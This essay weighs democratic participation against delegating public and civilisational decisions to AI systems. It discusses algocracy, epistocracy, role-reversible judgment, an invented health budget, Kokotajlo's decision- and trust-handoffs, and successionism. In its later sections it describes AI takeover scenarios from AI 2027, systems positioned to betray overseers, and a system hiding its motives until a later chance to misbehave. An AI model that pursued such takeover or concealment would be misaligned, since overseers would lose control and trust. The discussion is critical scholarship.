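An obvious objection is that one resident has little say over the rules of a large group. Among 300,000 voters, a single vote almost never changes the result, and those who lose live under a rule they opposed. The best answer is that the group makes the rules and each member has an equal part in making them, just as a violinist in a large orchestra takes part in the performance even if nobody would notice her stopping. This answer is reasonable, but it implies that taking part has rather little value for each person in a national election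 and much more on a jury or a parish council, where members can talk to each other and change the outcome.

The argument also allows more delegation than Rousseau's remark suggests. A woman doesn't lose her freedom by hiring an accountant. Similarly, if residents vote to let a system choose building sites, the arrangement is still their own, but only as long as they can vote to end it. Even a unanimous vote for a permanent handover would leave the residents' children living under an arrangement the children had no part in making.

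### Not being ruled by a superior

Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* with List, also argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. The philosopher Niko Kolodny justifies democracy with a related claim, that people should not stand below others in a hierarchy. On this view, an equal vote matters mainly because nobody else has a bigger one, and less because of what each voter can achieve with it.

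This argument may not count against AI at all. If an AI system decided for everyone alike, no resident would have power over another, whereas under most councils some residents do. If the system is only a tool, like a thermostat, residents are not subordinate to it, and their complaint is against the people who control it. But if it has aims of its own and could change how it treats people, it is in the same position as the kindly master. The argument from equal standing therefore gets stronger as AI systems become more independent.

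The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that computer-driven decisions would treat people more equally than officials do. They protect minorities, he says, by leaving less room for officials' discretion and the unconscious bias that comes with it. He even suggests that some unease about automation comes from a privileged majority who can expect officials to be biased in their favour. John Danaher discusses this argument in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), an article about public decisions that rely on algorithms. He does not endorse it, because programmers can introduce bias when they turn a task into code, but he accepts that careful design might reduce that bias.

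Zarsky's point challenges the assumption that human decisions are the egalitarian option. A resident whom the council has ignored for twenty years formally has equal standing, but she might prefer fair treatment by a machine. Defenders of equal standing can reply that she should have both, but they must concede that her vote has not been enough to get her fair treatment so far.

### What the losing side is owed

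A council that puts the clinic on Mill Lane also makes people on Park Street pay for it. They need a reason to accept this beyond the threat of a fine. An ordinary vote gives them several. The council heard their case, counted their representatives equally, and may decide differently after the next election. An AI system could instead offer the reason that it is more likely than they are to be right.

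Philosophers disagree about whether that would be enough. Danaher distinguishes pure instrumentalists, who judge a procedure's legitimacy by its results alone, from pure proceduralists, who look for virtues that do not depend on results, such as letting the people affected understand the process and contribute to it. He favours a mixture. A pure instrumentalist might have to approve of treating witnesses cruelly if this made verdicts more accurate, and a pure proceduralist might have to approve of a respectful process that plainly led to disaster.

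The philosopher David Estlund shows how a concern for results can lead to an argument for epistocracy, his term for rule by those who know. Suppose that decisions can be better or worse by some standard independent of how people made them, and that some people are better than others at telling which is which. If good results confer legitimacy, a government would be more legitimate with those people in charge. Estlund regards this argument as a threat because its assumptions look harmless but most people reject its conclusion. He responds by denying that being right entitles anyone to rule. He holds that the people under a procedure must also be able to accept it for reasons they can understand.

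An AI system with a better record than any human expert would fit Estlund's argument even more closely than an expert does. His answer would apply to the system too, but that answer is weakened by the fact that anyone can understand the reason "This system's decisions save more lives than ours did", even with no idea how the system works. Experiments could test whether people on the losing side of a decision would accept such a reason, but whether they ought to accept it depends on how much understanding they are owed.

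### The threat of algocracy

Danaher argues that people are owed more than a good record of decisions. He uses the word "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so shape and limit what people can do within it. This can happen without any machine seizing power. He borrows a comparison from the sociologist A. Aneesh, in which prices guide behaviour in a market, rules in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy.

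Danaher worries about the opacity of such systems, meaning that people cannot follow the reasoning behind a decision even when nobody is hiding anything. He sets aside the common worry that these systems collect data about people in secret, which he calls the hiddenness concern, because it is mainly about privacy. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy, and he thinks the threat can grow unnoticed because each new system brings real benefits.

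Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an example. Shopkeepers have traditionally kept similar goods together so that anyone could learn the layout. Amazon's software instead assigns each item to whatever shelf has space and records its barcode. This method wastes less stock and fills orders faster. But although a worker knows what the system is for and roughly how it works, she cannot find anything unless the software plots her route. Danaher fears that something similar could happen to public decisions on a larger scale.

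Danaher argues that citizens need more than a warehouse worker's rough understanding. If a tax office uses an algorithm to choose whom to audit, telling people that it looks for likely evaders is not enough, because the office can force people to do things. To respect them as moral equals, it must let them examine and challenge the factors that led to their being chosen, though they need not follow every line of code.

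He gives three reasons why this is hard to arrange. Companies and governments keep many algorithms secret. Systems that learn from data produce rules that even their programmers may be unable to explain. And each algorithm usually works on top of others, so understanding one may explain little. The second reason looks somewhat different now that language models can explain a decision in plain words to anyone who asks. But the explanation may not describe what produced the decision, and a fluent but wrong account could make people more confident without informing them any better.

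Danaher is also pessimistic about the remedies. Human review, which European Union law already required for some automated decisions when he wrote, fails if nobody can interpret the system. If only specialists can interpret it, citizens and judges must take the specialists' word, and rule by experts (epistocracy) replaces rule by algorithms (algocracy). Drugs or implants that improved people's thinking would probably not improve it enough. Letting citizens record officials would give citizens more data without helping them understand it.

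One proposed remedy is a personal AI assistant that explains other systems to its owner. Danaher took his evidence from chess, where teams of people and computers were then playing the best games. The strongest human players did not make the best partners because they second-guessed the machine too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. If the same happened in government, the assistant would help its owner most when she followed its advice, and she would be no closer to taking part in decisions.

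*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate but rejects Danaher's explanation. It argues that opacity does this only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Suppose a woman cannot appeal against a refused benefit because nobody can tell her why the office refused it. On this account, the office wrongs her by denying her an appeal, and the opacity matters because it caused the denial. This seems right about individual cases such as benefits and audits. If so, the problem would also be easier to fix, since an office could reverse refusals on request without explaining them.

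Danaher's first premise also combines understanding with participation, though people can have one without the other. A published points formula for council housing is easy to understand, but the applicants may have had no part in writing it. A referendum on whether to keep an opaque system lets people participate without much understanding of it. Better tools for explaining AI could therefore solve the problem of understanding and leave people with no more say than before. The argument from legitimacy would then depend on participation alone, and its defenders would need one of the other arguments to explain why participation matters.

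### Dignity

Some religious writers start from the person rather than the decision procedure. The stated subject of Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of Catholic teaching, is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, and the choice of date connects AI to that letter's concerns. *Rerum Novarum* told employers to respect each worker's dignity as a person and condemned using people as mere instruments of profit.

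Safeguarding a person could mean more than keeping her healthy, housed and safe, which an AI system might do very well. In much religious and secular thought, a person is also someone who can deliberate and answer for what she does. This suggests an argument for participation. Capable adults have a worth that others must respect, and part of respecting it is treating them as able to judge matters that concern them. An arrangement that looks after them without ever asking for their judgement treats them as if they were unable to judge. A hospital that cured its patients without consulting them would be open to the same complaint.

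Catholic teaching has a more specific principle for groups. Under subsidiarity, which Pius XI set out in 1931, larger bodies should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. This seems to imply that a town that can choose a clinic reasonably well should keep doing so, even if a national AI system would choose somewhat better.

The argument from dignity has a limit, as its defenders would readily admit. They hold that newborn babies and people with advanced dementia have full dignity, although they take no part in public decisions. So people cannot lose their dignity by losing their say. The complaint must be that others fail to respect it, and whether they do depends on how and why the decision moved elsewhere. A council does not disrespect anyone by asking an AI system to plan its winter gritting routes. The people whom a bad decision would kill also have dignity, so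 appealing to dignity cannot by itself settle a conflict between having a say and staying alive.

### Knowing what a decision is like

Another group of arguments starts from the fact that people live with the results of their decisions and AI systems don't. This fact is used to support two different claims. One is about knowledge, that people who live with a decision know things about it that others miss. The other is about vulnerability, that whoever decides should be someone who could have been subject to the decision.

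John Dewey wrote in 1927 that the person wearing a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. For example, a planner's map may show that Mill Lane is ten minutes from the bus station, but a resident with a pushchair knows that the footbridge has forty steps.

An AI system trained on personal testimony considerably weakens this argument. Its training data may include thousands of accounts by parents, wheelchair users and people with chronic illness, and on many subjects it could have more information about their lives than any councillor does. Some gaps would remain, because people who write little contribute little to the data, and nobody has yet described the effects of an untried policy. But a system could fill many of these gaps by collecting more information from residents, and the resident with the pushchair would then supply information without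 making the decision. Dewey's own comparison divides the roles in the same way, since the customer reports that the shoe pinches and the shoemaker repairs it.

Another gap is harder to fill because people do not always have an opinion to report. A resident asked how many minutes of extra travel she would accept to keep the old maternity ward open may have no answer until she has to settle the matter with others. Past testimony cannot contain a view she has not yet formed. A system could predict what she would conclude, but that raises the same problem as the registrar and the marriage certificate, so the argument from knowledge ends up relying on self-government.

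Improvements in AI do much less to weaken the argument from vulnerability. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend this argument for courts in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They argue that judgement in a democracy should be role-reversible, meaning that the people who judge could themselves be judged. They add, partly in fun, that the law will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. A juror can look at the defendant and think "there but for the grace of God go I", which they believe makes the verdict a product of self-rule. They claim that this explains some of the main features of jury trials and is among the best reasons to keep them, but not that jury trials arose for this reason.

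More training data makes no difference here, because the argument concerns the judge's position rather than the judge's knowledge. A system could describe prison better than any former prisoner and still not be at risk of imprisonment. In a follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say that role-reversibility gives a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines become better by every measure of usefulness. They also connect role-reversibility with mercy, which they consider central to a humane legal system and impossible to automate even in principle.

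The claim about mercy is the more doubtful of the two. A system could hand down lenient sentences, and could do so for the reasons that move a kind judge. For Henderson and Brennan-Marquez to be right, mercy must be more than leniency in the right cases. Perhaps only someone who might one day need mercy can give it. That idea is attractive, but a defendant may care more about being released than about who released her. She may also know that human judges are more merciful to some kinds of people than to others.

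In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) raises a more general objection. He accepts that democracy needs role-reversibility while judges are human, but argues that it is a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if judges should be vulnerable so that they take care, a judge that took care for some other reason would do just as well. The objection succeeds against every version of the argument that treats vulnerability as a means. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can still say that being judged by one's equals is part of self-rule rather than a means to it. The argument from vulnerability then withstands the objection, but only as a form of the arguments from self-government and equal standing.

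The requirement is also hard for human deciders to meet. A well-paid judge is very unlikely to face trial for benefit fraud, and no man on a health board will ever need the maternity ward. The requirement is weak if a bare possibility of changing places is enough, but if those who judge must run a real risk of it, the requirement disqualifies many current deciders and favours choosing deciders by lot.

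### Courts, central banks and experts

People already live under many decisions they neither make nor understand. Judges strike down popular laws, central banks set interest rates using models that few voters could follow, and drug regulators decide which medicines doctors may prescribe. Most people accept these arrangements, largely because amateurs would do worse. If that justifies leaving decisions to human experts, it is hard to see why it would not also justify leaving them to AI systems with greater expertise.

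Danaher replies that deference to experts is a compromise that people should overcome if they can, and that AI could make the gap between experts and citizens too wide for the compromise to be acceptable. This is consistent, but it commits him to saying that an independent central bank is something of a defect. Many countries made their central banks independent because politicians were tempted to cut interest rates before elections. Voters who support this have decided they would be worse off with more say over interest rates.

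A better reply is that these bodies hold limited authority that others can take back. A legislature sets the central bank's aim and can change it, parliaments can amend most of the laws that judges interpret, and patients can refuse treatment. The officials are also residents, and a committee can question them in words its members understand. All of this requires citizens to keep control over who makes each decision and on what terms, but not to make it themselves. That is a weaker demand than staying at the centre of every decision, and an AI system could in principle meet it.

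The comparison also covers only one institution at a time. A country that has handed over control of interest rates still argues about schools, hospitals and war, which keeps its citizens practised at arguing. If it handed over those subjects too, each step might resemble the creation of a central bank, but by the end no legislature would have enough knowledge or confidence to take anything back. This is a good reason to be wary of precedents, though it isn't an objection to any particular handover.

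### An invented health budget

This view is hardest to defend when people die because others kept their say in a decision. In an invented example, a region has 500,000 residents, with 400,000 in a city and 100,000 in a valley. An elected board divides the health budget. An AI system could prevent more deaths by dividing the same money differently, and everyone agrees that its estimates are accurate.

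| Deaths prevented each year | City | Valley | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected board | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| AI system | 390 | 70 | 460 |
| AI system, with a minimum of 90 for the valley | 350 | 90 | 440 |

Keeping the board means 60 more deaths a year. On average, this raises each resident's yearly risk of death by about 1 in 8,300, which is close to an American's average risk of dying in a road crash in 2023. Many people accept a risk of that size for the convenience of driving, so it would not be absurd to accept it for self-government. But unlike drivers, who mostly choose their own risk, the board's supporters would be choosing it for everyone. The 60 people who die also lose their part in all later decisions, and a defender of participation ought to count that loss.

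If the argument from self-government is right, the region may adopt the AI budget if residents vote for it and can reverse the vote, but a ministry may not impose it on them. The argument doesn't specify how many lives would outweigh residents' authorship of the budget. Even its defenders must weigh the two somehow, since few people would keep the board if that meant 4,000 more deaths a year, or abolish it to save one life a year.

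Equal standing is hard to apply here. Each resident has one vote under the board, yet the board prevents 100 deaths per 100,000 people in the valley and only 75 per 100,000 in the city. The AI system roughly reverses this, preventing 70 in the valley and about 98 in the city. City residents could fairly say that an equal vote had not given them equal protection. But if a company or ministry had told the system how to weigh the two areas, valley residents would be subject to the judgement of people they could not vote out.

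The argument from legitimacy is strongest in the valley, where 30 more people a year would die. Valley residents can understand that the budget saves more lives overall, but that doesn't explain why they should bear the losses. The city has four-fifths of the voters and could have imposed the same budget through the board, but valley members could then have argued, bargained for a better ambulance service, and tried again the next year.

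Since everyone accepts the estimates, the argument from knowledge no longer applies. The argument from vulnerability still has some force, because board members and their families use these hospitals and the system never will. But a resident who did not know where in the region she would live, and who cared mainly about surviving, would still choose the system. Dignity matters both for residents who would like their judgement to count and for the 60 who would otherwise die.

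One way to ease the conflict is to delegate the budget for a year at a time and leave the board free to take it back. This works only if the board could still do the job. Suppose it stayed in practice by setting the budget itself one year in five, and that this led to 60 more deaths every five years, or 12 a year on average. Suppose also that the system might someday fail badly, and that an unpractised board would lose 240 more lives than a practised one before it recovered. Practice would then save more lives than it lost, on average, if the chance of such a failure were above 5% a year, since 5% of 240 is 12. The board could instead draw up a practice budget every year and not use it. No lives would be lost that way, though people may take less care over decisions that have no effect.

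Someone who cares only about saving lives could accept all of this when the risk of failure is high. Defenders of participation would disagree with that person when the risk is low, because they would give up something to keep the power to take decisions back, even if they never expected to need it.

Another way is to divide decisions by type. Residents could decide how much the valley may lose out, and leave the choice of treatments and clinics to the system. The last row of the table shows a board that requires at least 90 prevented deaths in the valley. With this requirement, the AI budget prevents 20 fewer deaths a year than it would unrestricted, but still 40 more than the board did alone. Residents can see this trade-off and argue about whether to accept it.

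The types of question are hard to tell apart. A change to a cancer screening programme may look technical until somebody notices that it moves money from people in their forties to people in their seventies. Somebody has to decide which questions go to the board, and if the AI system does this, it controls the agenda for decisions that people meant to keep for themselves.

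## The view that AI systems should take over major decisions

Some people would give an AI system the region's whole health budget and, in time, most other decisions that matter. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that writes scenarios about advanced AI. His *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes a decision-handoff, in which AI systems in practice make the important choices, from a trust-handoff, in which people reach a point where AI systems could betray them and nobody could stop it, so they rely on the systems not to. Giving AI systems these decisions could involve either handoff or both.

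### The child king and the Grand Vizier

Programming offers small examples of both. A programmer who lets an AI assistant write most of her code has handed over trust if the assistant could hide security flaws too subtle for her to notice. If she also stops choosing how to organise the code and accepts any suggestion that isn't obviously unreasonable, she has handed over decisions.

Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with much larger handoffs. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, American AI systems negotiate a complex treaty with their Chinese counterpart. A human Oversight Committee has the authority to refuse, but its members have stopped objecting because each time they did, the systems patiently explained why they were wrong and persuaded them. Kokotajlo compares this to a child king who leaves his kingdom to a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider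 who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's mind rather than the king's.

The comparison is a practical test of whether decisions have been handed over, because it ignores who signs the documents. But it works only on questions where the king and the vizier would disagree. If the vizier always did what the king wanted, an outsider could predict the kingdom's policy from either of them.

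Trust can pass to AI systems well before decisions do. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the systems are on course from about September 2027 to take over, yet for months afterwards politicians and chief executives keep giving orders and the systems obey them. The reverse order is harder to imagine, because AI systems would have to make all the major decisions while other systems and human monitors watched them too closely for them to seize power.

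A system can also deserve trust and still be the wrong one to decide. Kokotajlo imagines a charity's board choosing a chief executive. One candidate would never lie to the board and would leave if dismissed, but her attitude to risk differs from the board's, and under her the charity would drift away from what the board wants.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post suggested adding an "epistemic handoff", or handoff of judgement. A president might make every decision herself but rely on briefings that an AI system wrote. Similarly, the child king could overrule his vizier daily and change very little if everything he knew about the neighbouring kingdom came from the vizier.

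Another commenter, Onni, called both of Kokotajlo's concepts "slippery". A company's employees could ruin it if they all agreed to, but few people would say that the shareholders had handed them trust. Almost any automated economy might also count as a trust-handoff, since its AI systems could do great harm if they all acted together. Kokotajlo accepted that both handoffs are matters of degree and admitted being somewhat dissatisfied with the terms. The objection applies more strongly to trust-handoff than to decision-handoff, because trust-handoff depends on what AI systems could do if they tried, while an observer can look for decision-handoff in decisions people have already made.

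Kokotajlo does not advocate an early handoff. His group has called for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But he thinks a handoff could be the least bad option in some cases, for example if an arms race were about to become a world war, or if two rival states trusted AI systems to enforce a treaty but did not trust each other. He expects powerful people to trust AI systems too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and to hand over decisions to them too late, when keeping a human in the loop mostly slows things down.

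### The case for AI systems that reflect on morality

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger, wrote *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He argues that people should aim to eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their values as a result. He compares this decision-handoff to electing representatives and to the way each generation leaves the world to the next.

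He would wait until the systems met six conditions. They should have no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, remain willing to revise their values, and have preferences stable enough to change only for good reasons. They should also be far more intelligent than people and have done well at lower-stakes work, such as running a company. Until then, people would make the major decisions in consultation with AI.

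His argument has four main steps, each of which needs a premise that somebody could reject.

| Step | Premise it needs |
|---|---|
| AI systems could make better decisions than people | Developers can give a system virtue as well as intelligence |
| Reflective systems would more often be right about moral questions | Moral questions have right answers, or at least fair compromises, and careful reasoning leads towards them |
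| They would make fewer catastrophic moral errors | People neglect others partly through lack of thought, and would often ignore advice to stop |
| A handoff would disenfranchise fewer beings than the default course | Most future minds will be digital, and people might deny them a say |

On the first step, Bentham's Bulldog claims that AI has advantages in virtue, intellect and speed. Evolution shaped people without regard to morality, whereas developers can aim for compassion and honesty from the start. He thinks present models are already kinder and more reflective than people. He suspects he would prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents if it were coherent enough to be president. However, good manners in conversation are weak evidence of how a system would use power, and he agrees that nobody should hand over anything important on that basis.

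The second step matters so much to him because moral theories can rate the same future very differently. Totalism ranks populations by their total welfare, while critical-level theories count a life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds some threshold. Suppose one future contains a million people with a welfare of 1 each, and another a thousand people with a welfare of 100 each. Under totalism, they score 1,000,000 and 100,000, so the crowded future is better. Under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 2, they score minus 1,000,000 and plus 98,000, so the crowded future is a disaster. A civilisation that spread across space while following the wrong theory could lose nearly all the value it might have had.

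If no theory is objectively right, Bentham's Bulldog would have the systems act like a parliament, with seats in proportion to the views people would hold after ideal reflection. He guesses that such a compromise would be worth less than 10% of the best possible future. He also guesses that a future not guided by moral values would be worth less than 10% of the compromise, and so less than 1% of the best future.

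For the third step, Bentham's Bulldog quotes the philosopher Evan Williams, who doubts that any past society avoided systematic discrimination, needless war and torture. It would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no error on that scale. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that our error may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals, which most people have never considered. A system that examined each decision on moral grounds would at least notice such things. He doubts that the system's advice would be enough, since people who decide that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. He compares letting people veto a wiser system's decisions to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves.

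Several of his views make the final step easier to accept. People could keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems decided how to use the rest of space. He also suggests that a handoff could happen through ordinary politics, if states gave digital minds the vote and those minds came to outnumber people. He finds it plausible that democratic participation is valuable only for its results, since few people object that children can't vote or that patients don't choose which cancer drugs researchers develop.

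### A worthy successor

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning, expects a larger change. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to digital intelligence, or to people augmented by it, is inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works.
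3. They will go on to build superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

This is a forecast, and Sutton treats the question of how to feel about it as a choice. People could see AI systems as their offspring and be proud of them, or see them as strangers and be horrified. He favours pride, because he regards the arrival of designed intelligence as one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. In the abstract of a talk, Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, opposes "centralized control based on fear/safety" of AI, as he does of people. He has also argued that keeping powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

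Daniel Faggella, who founded the research firm Emerj, sets a stricter test. His interview series is about a "worthy successor", and his *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* describes the subject of the series as intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Greater intelligence may be necessary, but the word "deserve" implies that it is not sufficient. His interview with Wright (2026), in *AI After Us*, covered the traits a successor should have, which kinds of succession to avoid, and whether it matters that AI is sentient. Sentience may matter because a successor with no experiences could steer the future very efficiently without anyone being there to benefit.

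Faggella also treats succession as a political choice. Wood and Chace, who interviewed him for the London Futurists podcast, explain his term "political singularity" as the moment when the public realises that the most important question is whether, and under what conditions, to create an AI with godlike powers. Sutton's forecast gives people much less scope to decide against creating one.

Sutton and Faggella also differ over values. When Patel proposed giving AI systems good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give. He thought it "kind of aggressive" for anyone to insist that the future go their way. Faggella's test, by contrast, needs a standard that a successor could fail to meet. Bentham's Bulldog is closer to Faggella, since he says he prefers a worthy successor to an "eternal hominid kingdom". The idea of a worthy successor does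 not by itself guarantee that people will even benefit, but Bentham's Bulldog would guarantee them a place and some resources. He would also regulate who may build powerful AI, perhaps through a single international project, though Sutton's objection to centralised control seems to count against that plan.

Sutton's fourth reason is weaker than he suggests. The cleverest people seldom run countries, because power also depends on property, organisation and luck. He could fairly reply that the gap between people and a superintelligence would be much wider than any gap between two people. But even if succession is certain, it might be bad. Sutton said that most people have never had much influence over states or atom bombs, and that he was open to change because he thought the present situation "pretty bad". Patel answered that someone in Russia in the 1900s could have wanted change but would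 still have needed to know what kind before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled to it because they were here first. That is a reason for modesty, but it doesn't help anyone decide which changes to support.

Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary and not imposed. It is hard to see how an inevitable succession could be voluntary for people who object to it. Perhaps each step could be voluntary, as when people adopt a new technology one by one, but those who refused would still live in a world the others had made.

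*A case against successionism for galaxy-brain Gavin* challenges succession on impartial grounds. It relies on the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. It argues that life has improved itself from the primordial soup to modern civilisation, while people still drive most improvements in AI, so an impartial observer should expect humanity to be more likely to keep improving. This comparison is rather generous to humanity because it counts billions of years of evolution before people existed as part of their record. The same history might also count towards the record of a successor that learned from human civilisation. The argument is more convincing as a warning against replacing something that has a long record with something that has almost none.

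### Knowing when to rely on a system

Before an AI system takes over major decisions, somebody has to establish that it is fit to make them. Bentham's Bulldog suggests watching how the system behaves when it has the chance to misbehave, examining its internal workings for hidden motives, and asking professional philosophers whether it does philosophy better than the best humans.

Handing major decisions to AI systems is supposed to help most where the systems reach moral conclusions that people reject. Examiners can test a chess program by whether it wins, but they have no known correct answers against which to check these moral conclusions. If they count every disagreement as an error, they will choose a system that shares their mistakes. To avoid this, they need some other way to tell when the system is right and they are wrong.

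The best reply is that people can often recognise a good argument for a conclusion they would never have reached, just as a mathematician can check a proof she could not have found. Researchers might also test a system on the past, for example by training it only on texts from before 1700 and seeing whether it works out that slavery is wrong. Success would show that the system could anticipate present-day morality, but handing major decisions to it requires it to be right where present-day morality is wrong.

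A good record on lower-stakes decisions is only limited evidence that a system can be trusted with major ones. If a system makes 300 important business decisions without a serious failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate also assumes that later decisions resemble the earlier ones. A system that was waiting for a later opportunity to misbehave would have the same record.

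One commenter on *Types of Handoff to AIs*, who had written about deferring to AI while working with the research group Redwood Research, listed three requirements for a full handoff of decisions to AI to go well. The systems must be wise and competent at tasks that are extremely hard to check, such as setting an AI company's safety strategy. They must really be trying to do those tasks well, and they must not be seeking power for themselves. He thought competence and effort might be bigger obstacles than power-seeking.

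Bentham's Bulldog says that in 500 years people will either know whether they have solved alignment or be dead. Survival would rule out a hostile system able to kill everyone, but a well-meaning system with a mistaken theory of welfare could run the world for 500 years without anyone discovering the mistake. He also proposes that governments hand over power only if the leading models from several companies agree on a plan. This would be a reasonable guard against one company's private agenda, but models trained on much the same texts could share a moral error.

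Defenders of a handoff can reply that voters have never had proof of a president's moral reliability either, but voters can remove a president, and officials can refuse her orders. After a trust-handoff, people would have no such protection unless the AI systems chose to respect it. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants early handoffs to be reversible by law, through something like a constitutional convention. Cleo Nardo (2026), in *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, adds that AI systems might hand power back themselves, and sees this as a reason to preserve human institutions.

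How much assurance people need also depends on how much they hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) models a principal who is unsure about an AI system's accuracy, its values, and which problems it can reach and solve. She would delegate every decision to a system that shares her values only if she totally trusted its beliefs. If its values differ from hers, they must still match hers almost perfectly. She needs less assurance to delegate a single decision. For example, a council could let a system schedule its ambulances even if the system had odd views about art, because those views would not affect the schedule.

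Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* likewise treats deference as a matter of degree that can vary from task to task. People might defer to AI in areas that are hard to check and keep doing the work themselves elsewhere. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but success on many separate tasks doesn't establish that a system would do well at deciding the direction of a whole society, which is a different task.

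### Whose answer would it be?

Even if a system found the right answer to a moral question, people might object that they had not reached it themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies with the example of a man about to drink a liquid that he doesn't know is poisonous. The man has a reason not to drink it, because he would refuse it if he knew more. Bentham's Bulldog argues that, in the same way, people have reason to do now what they would want if they were wiser.

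The example is persuasive because the man already wants to live, and the warning helps him do so. It is less clear that people have any present aim that would lead them to fill distant galaxies with digital minds, even if an idealised version of them would approve. There might also be several quite different idealised versions of each person to choose from, depending on which books they read first or whom they argued with.

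A defender could say that people don't need to reach an answer themselves when the question is factual. Nobody minds that a theorem is true without their consent, and if slavery is wrong, a slave-owner isn't excused because he hasn't reached that conclusion himself. This reply works for moral questions that resemble slavery. But a town choosing between a clinic and a swimming pool may have no right answer to discover until its residents settle what they care about. On such questions, residents lose something if they never work out the answer themselves, even if the one they are given is correct, for the reasons that defenders of self-government give. Bentham's Bulldog suggests leaving local matters to people, which answers part of this complaint.

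His imagined parliament would also be sensitive to small errors if it decided by simple majority. He supposes, purely as an illustration, that after reflection 50% of people would be totalists, 30% would hold that only effects on particular people matter, and 20% would accept a critical-level theory. The totalists would then need another group's support to win a vote, but with 51% of the seats they would win every vote alone. An error of one percentage point in predicting what billions of people would think, under conditions nobody has observed, could therefore determine the future. Bargaining, or a rule that gave each group some share of the result, would make the outcome less fragile. But either people or AI would have to choose the rule before the parliament met.

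### The comparison with the default

Bentham's Bulldog mostly compares a handoff done well, after systems have met his six conditions, with the future he expects if people stay in charge and behave as they usually do. This comparison favours the handoff, because companies in a hurry might skip some of the conditions, and people with good AI advice might do better than they have so far.

His own guesses show how much depends on this. Suppose that a compromise future is worth 10, an unguided one is worth 1, and an attempted handoff produces either the compromise or a future worth 0. The attempt is worth making if its chance of success exceeds 10%. If people could achieve a future worth 5 by staying in charge, the chance would have to exceed 50%. If they could achieve only 1, but a failed handoff were worth -10, it would have to exceed 55%. Nobody knows any of these values, so the conclusion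 depends largely on how badly one expects people to do.

He could reply that human control is unstable because competition will push people to delegate. He could add that values will change over thousands of years unless today's are fixed for ever, as if ancient Egypt had imposed its own on everyone since. If so, the choice is between change guided by careful reasoning and change that favours whatever spreads fastest. This is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to keep both human control and present values indefinitely. But it leaves out a third possibility, that values change through argument among people, as attitudes to slavery did, with AI systems contributing.

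Bentham's Bulldog doubts that keeping power in human hands for now is safer than giving it to AI systems that might return it, since people have kept harmful institutions going for centuries. But people who wait can still hand over power later, as long as nobody takes the decision from them, while people who have handed it to a superintelligence can take it back only if the superintelligence lets them. Waiting is therefore more valuable the more doubt there is about the system. Waiting is also risky, because people may make irreversible mistakes in the meantime, so the case for an early handoff is strongest in an emergency and weakest when people have time to keep testing.

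### Minds that have no say

When only people make decisions, other beings have no say. If digital minds come to exist and can suffer, a council of people could treat them very badly without breaking any of its rules. Bentham's Bulldog cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as people, though he warns against taking the number literally. He concludes that handing major decisions to AI systems could benefit at least billions of beings for each person who lost a say.

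Digital minds might also have stronger claims than people do. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that some could benefit more than a person from the same resources, which would reduce the share people could defensibly claim. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, one way a being might have higher moral standing than people is by having much more of whatever gives people theirs, such as a capacity for pleasure.

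With numbers this large, the conclusion depends very little on the evidence that digital minds could have experiences. Even at a 1% chance that they could, a quadrillion digital minds per person would amount to an expected ten trillion beings with experiences. The same multiplication could justify almost any sacrifice by people now. A defender can answer that huge numbers sometimes do make huge differences, and that a future with vast populations of digital minds isn't far-fetched. Even so, the calculation supports taking care over digital minds' interests, but doesn't by itself show that an AI system should decide for them.

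Having interests does not by itself give anyone a vote. Babies and animals matter morally, but people make decisions on their behalf. A ruling AI system could neglect digital minds or create them to serve its own purposes, so it would not necessarily represent them. Minds that don't yet exist cannot take part in today's decisions, including decisions about how many of them to create.

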